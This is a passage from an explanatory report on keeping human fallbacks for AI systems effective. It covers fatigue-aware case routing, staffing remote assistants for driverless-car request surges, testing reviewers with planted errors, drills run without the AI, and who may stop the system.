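For the chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues exaggerated the fatigue to make differences between the methods visible, so the gain in a real hospital could be much smaller. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the AI was right on 65% of images, while the simulated person's accuracy fell from 70–90% to 40–50% after enough work. A system designed for this decline will naturally do better than one that isn't. The test shows that the method works if people tire in this way, but it doesn't show that they do.

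For the everyday images, most of Mou and colleagues' improvement came from learning the person's usual pattern over a session. Withholding all information about the person's recent answers made the result at most 0.36 points worse. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit from a timetable that sends doctors fewer borderline cases late in a shift, without keeping a running record of each doctor's mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor workers.

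Rest is the more obvious remedy for fatigue. Zhang and colleagues mention a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when 50 was typical. An AI that quietly took over the last hundred cases would help, but so would a daily limit of 50. Neither paper tested extra breaks or a second person. Sending fewer cases to a tired person also reduces oversight of the AI, and if the system stops sending that person cases altogether, it can't detect when they have recovered.

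### How many people to have on duty

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026. Suppose an assistant needs 30 seconds per request, which is an invented figure. Together, the 70 assistants could answer 140 requests a minute. If each car asked for help once an hour, an average of 50 requests would arrive each minute, which would keep 25 assistants busy and make the other 45 seem unnecessary.

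Suppose 500 cars send requests at once. At 140 answers a minute, the last car waits just over three and a half minutes. New requests keep arriving at the usual 50 a minute, so the backlog shrinks by only 90 a minute and takes 5.6 minutes to clear.

A manager who staffed for the average load plus a small margin might choose 30 assistants, who can answer 60 requests a minute. This would cut the staff by a little more than half, but the spare capacity by almost nine-tenths. On an ordinary day hardly anyone would notice. But if 500 cars asked for help at once, the last would wait over eight minutes, and the queue would take 50 minutes to clear because new requests would take up all but 10 of the 60 answers a minute.

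The problem is hard to see in a daily average, because at 50 a minute the cars send 72,000 requests a day, and 500 more would raise that total by less than 1%. In a power cut like San Francisco's, each car may also need help more than once, because a car that passes one dark signal soon reaches another. If 500 cars each tried to ask every two minutes, they would send 250 requests a minute, and even 70 assistants would have a queue until the power returned.

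A company can respond in several ways:

| Remedy | Effect when 500 cars ask at once | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Have 250 assistants on duty | The last car waits one minute | On average, 225 assistants have nothing to do |
| Let cars resolve four in five of these requests alone | The last car waits 43 seconds | The cars lose a check, and it works only for causes the company foresaw |
| Have cars pull over after a minute without an answer | 360 cars try to pull over | Some have no clear path or nowhere to stop, and passengers still wait |
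| Suspend service | No new trips add to the queue | Cars already waiting still need help, and customers lose their rides |

Pulling over should come first, because it limits the harm whatever caused the surge and still works if the mobile network fails. The company should also suspend new trips automatically once waits exceed a set limit. Reducing requests is worthwhile when the cause recurs, provided the company has checked how often the assistants' answers prevented a mistake. Adding staff is the best remedy for ordinary busy periods but an expensive one for rare disasters.

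More generally, if *N* cases arrive at once, each takes a person *s* minutes and the last must be finished within *W* minutes, the company needs about *Ns*/*W* people, plus those who handle the usual load. For the 500 cars, at half a minute each and with a one-minute limit, the formula gives 500 × 0.5/1 = 250 people. Staffing therefore depends as much on the acceptable wait as on the number of cases.

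Breast screening is at the other extreme. If the AI in Sweden's trial failed completely, returning to double reading would require about 80% more readings. A clinic that had cut its staff to match the reduced workload would quickly fall behind. But most screening mammograms can wait a week, so the clinic needs a plan for catching up, such as an agreement with a neighboring hospital, more than it needs a team on standby.

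### Testing people with planted errors

A fallback with enough people on duty still fails if they approve whatever the AI proposes. The most direct test is to plant errors among the AI's outputs and count how many the reviewers catch, as in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts.

A small test can mislead. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could be from 48% to 86%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60–78%. The company should plant errors its AI has actually made, because invented ones may be easier to spot. It should also include correct answers that look surprising, since a reviewer who rejects everything unusual would catch the planted errors but make the results worse.

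Planting errors also makes them more common, which may make reviewers more alert. If an AI errs once in 1,000 cases and the company plants an error in one of every 100, reviewers see about eleven times as many errors. The measured catch rate is then probably higher than the normal rate. The company can reduce this effect by spreading the planted errors over several months.

Testers need a reliable way to remove each planted error from the system. A software company can run the test on a copy of its system that can't reach live data. A hospital should use recorded cases with known outcomes, because an error planted in a real patient's file could remain there after the test. Reviewers should know that these tests take place, but not when. If managers use the results to punish individuals, reviewers will learn to look for test cases instead of errors.

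### Drills without the AI

A company can test whether people can do the work without the AI by switching it off for a few hours, or by simulating an outage where a real one would do harm. Planted errors don't test this. The company should record how many cases people finish, how many they get wrong and what they lack. For example, a support team may discover that only the AI system displays a customer's earlier chats.

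In software, the equivalent drill is to restore the live system from a backup onto a separate machine. PocketOS would have learned from this that its backup was badly out of date. Waymo could send its assistants hundreds of recorded questions in one minute without moving any cars. That would test both the program that assigns questions and the people who answer them.

The drill should also measure how long a handover takes, from the error to its correction. This time has four parts: detecting the error, finding a free person, waiting for that person to understand the case, and carrying out the correction. The total has to be shorter than the time before serious harm. Measuring each part separately shows what to fix. For example, more staff would shorten the wait for a free person, but not the five minutes a support worker needs to read a long chat.

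The slowest handovers matter more than the average. If 99 cars get an answer in five seconds and one waits ten minutes, the average wait is only about 11 seconds, but the delayed car could block an ambulance for those ten minutes.

### What happens after a handover

A quick handover can still end badly if the customer is already annoyed, as on Taobao. A company should therefore follow cases after the handover and record whether the problem was solved, whether it came back and what it cost to fix.

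Comparing these cases with those the AI kept would be unfair to the people, who get the harder ones. A better method is to randomly assign cases near the threshold to either the AI or a person. If people do no better, the threshold is too low. If they do much better, the company should hand cases over sooner. This is safe only where either choice would be acceptable, so a hospital shouldn't randomize cases that clearly need a doctor's review.

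People should also check a small random sample of the high-confidence cases that the AI handles alone. Otherwise the company will find the AI's errors mainly in low-confidence cases, and it won't notice when a policy change has made high-confidence answers wrong.

### Who may stop the system

Someone on duty must be able to stop the AI without asking permission. A written rule could shorten delays like Waymo's in San Francisco. For example, the shift supervisor could be required to suspend new trips once cars' waits for an answer have stayed above one minute for five minutes.

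The company should test this too. It can tell the supervisor during a drill that the limit has been exceeded, then time how long the service takes to stop. If she first phones three managers, she doesn't have the authority in practice. She also needs to know that nobody will blame her for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary, because otherwise she will wait until she is certain.

A fallback plan also needs a rule for restarting the AI. The AI can first run alongside people without acting on its answers, then resume its work in stages once those answers are reliable again, much as Utah planned for its prescription renewals.

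### Whether better models need fewer checks

Maintaining a human fallback takes time that a company could spend on other work, and it looks less necessary as models improve. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones on its difficult questions. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 gave more than six times as many right answers as wrong ones on a harder version of the test.

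This is a good argument for fewer routine approvals. A company that keeps every check it introduced for a 2024 model is probably wasting its employees' attention.

A better model is a weaker argument for testing the fallback less. Companies give better models more work, so the number of errors can rise while the error rate falls. If a new model errs a quarter as often but handles ten times as many cases, it makes two and a half times as many errors. Companies may also trust it with actions that do more harm when they go wrong. Improving the AI can make people and AI perform worse together, as it did in a user study that Nalisnick and colleagues cite.

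The tests also take much less time than routine review. If a case takes five minutes to review, checking 20,000 cases a year takes almost 1,700 hours, while reviewing 100 planted errors takes about eight. Preparation adds to that, and a drill may use up a whole shift, but neither takes much longer as the number of cases grows. As models improve, a company can reasonably move some of its spending from reviewing every case to testing the people who handle the cases that still need a person.

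Planted errors become more useful as real ones become rarer. A reviewer who checks 1,000 cases a week from an AI that errs once in 1,000 will encounter about one real error a week. She would need almost two years to encounter 100, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model several times.
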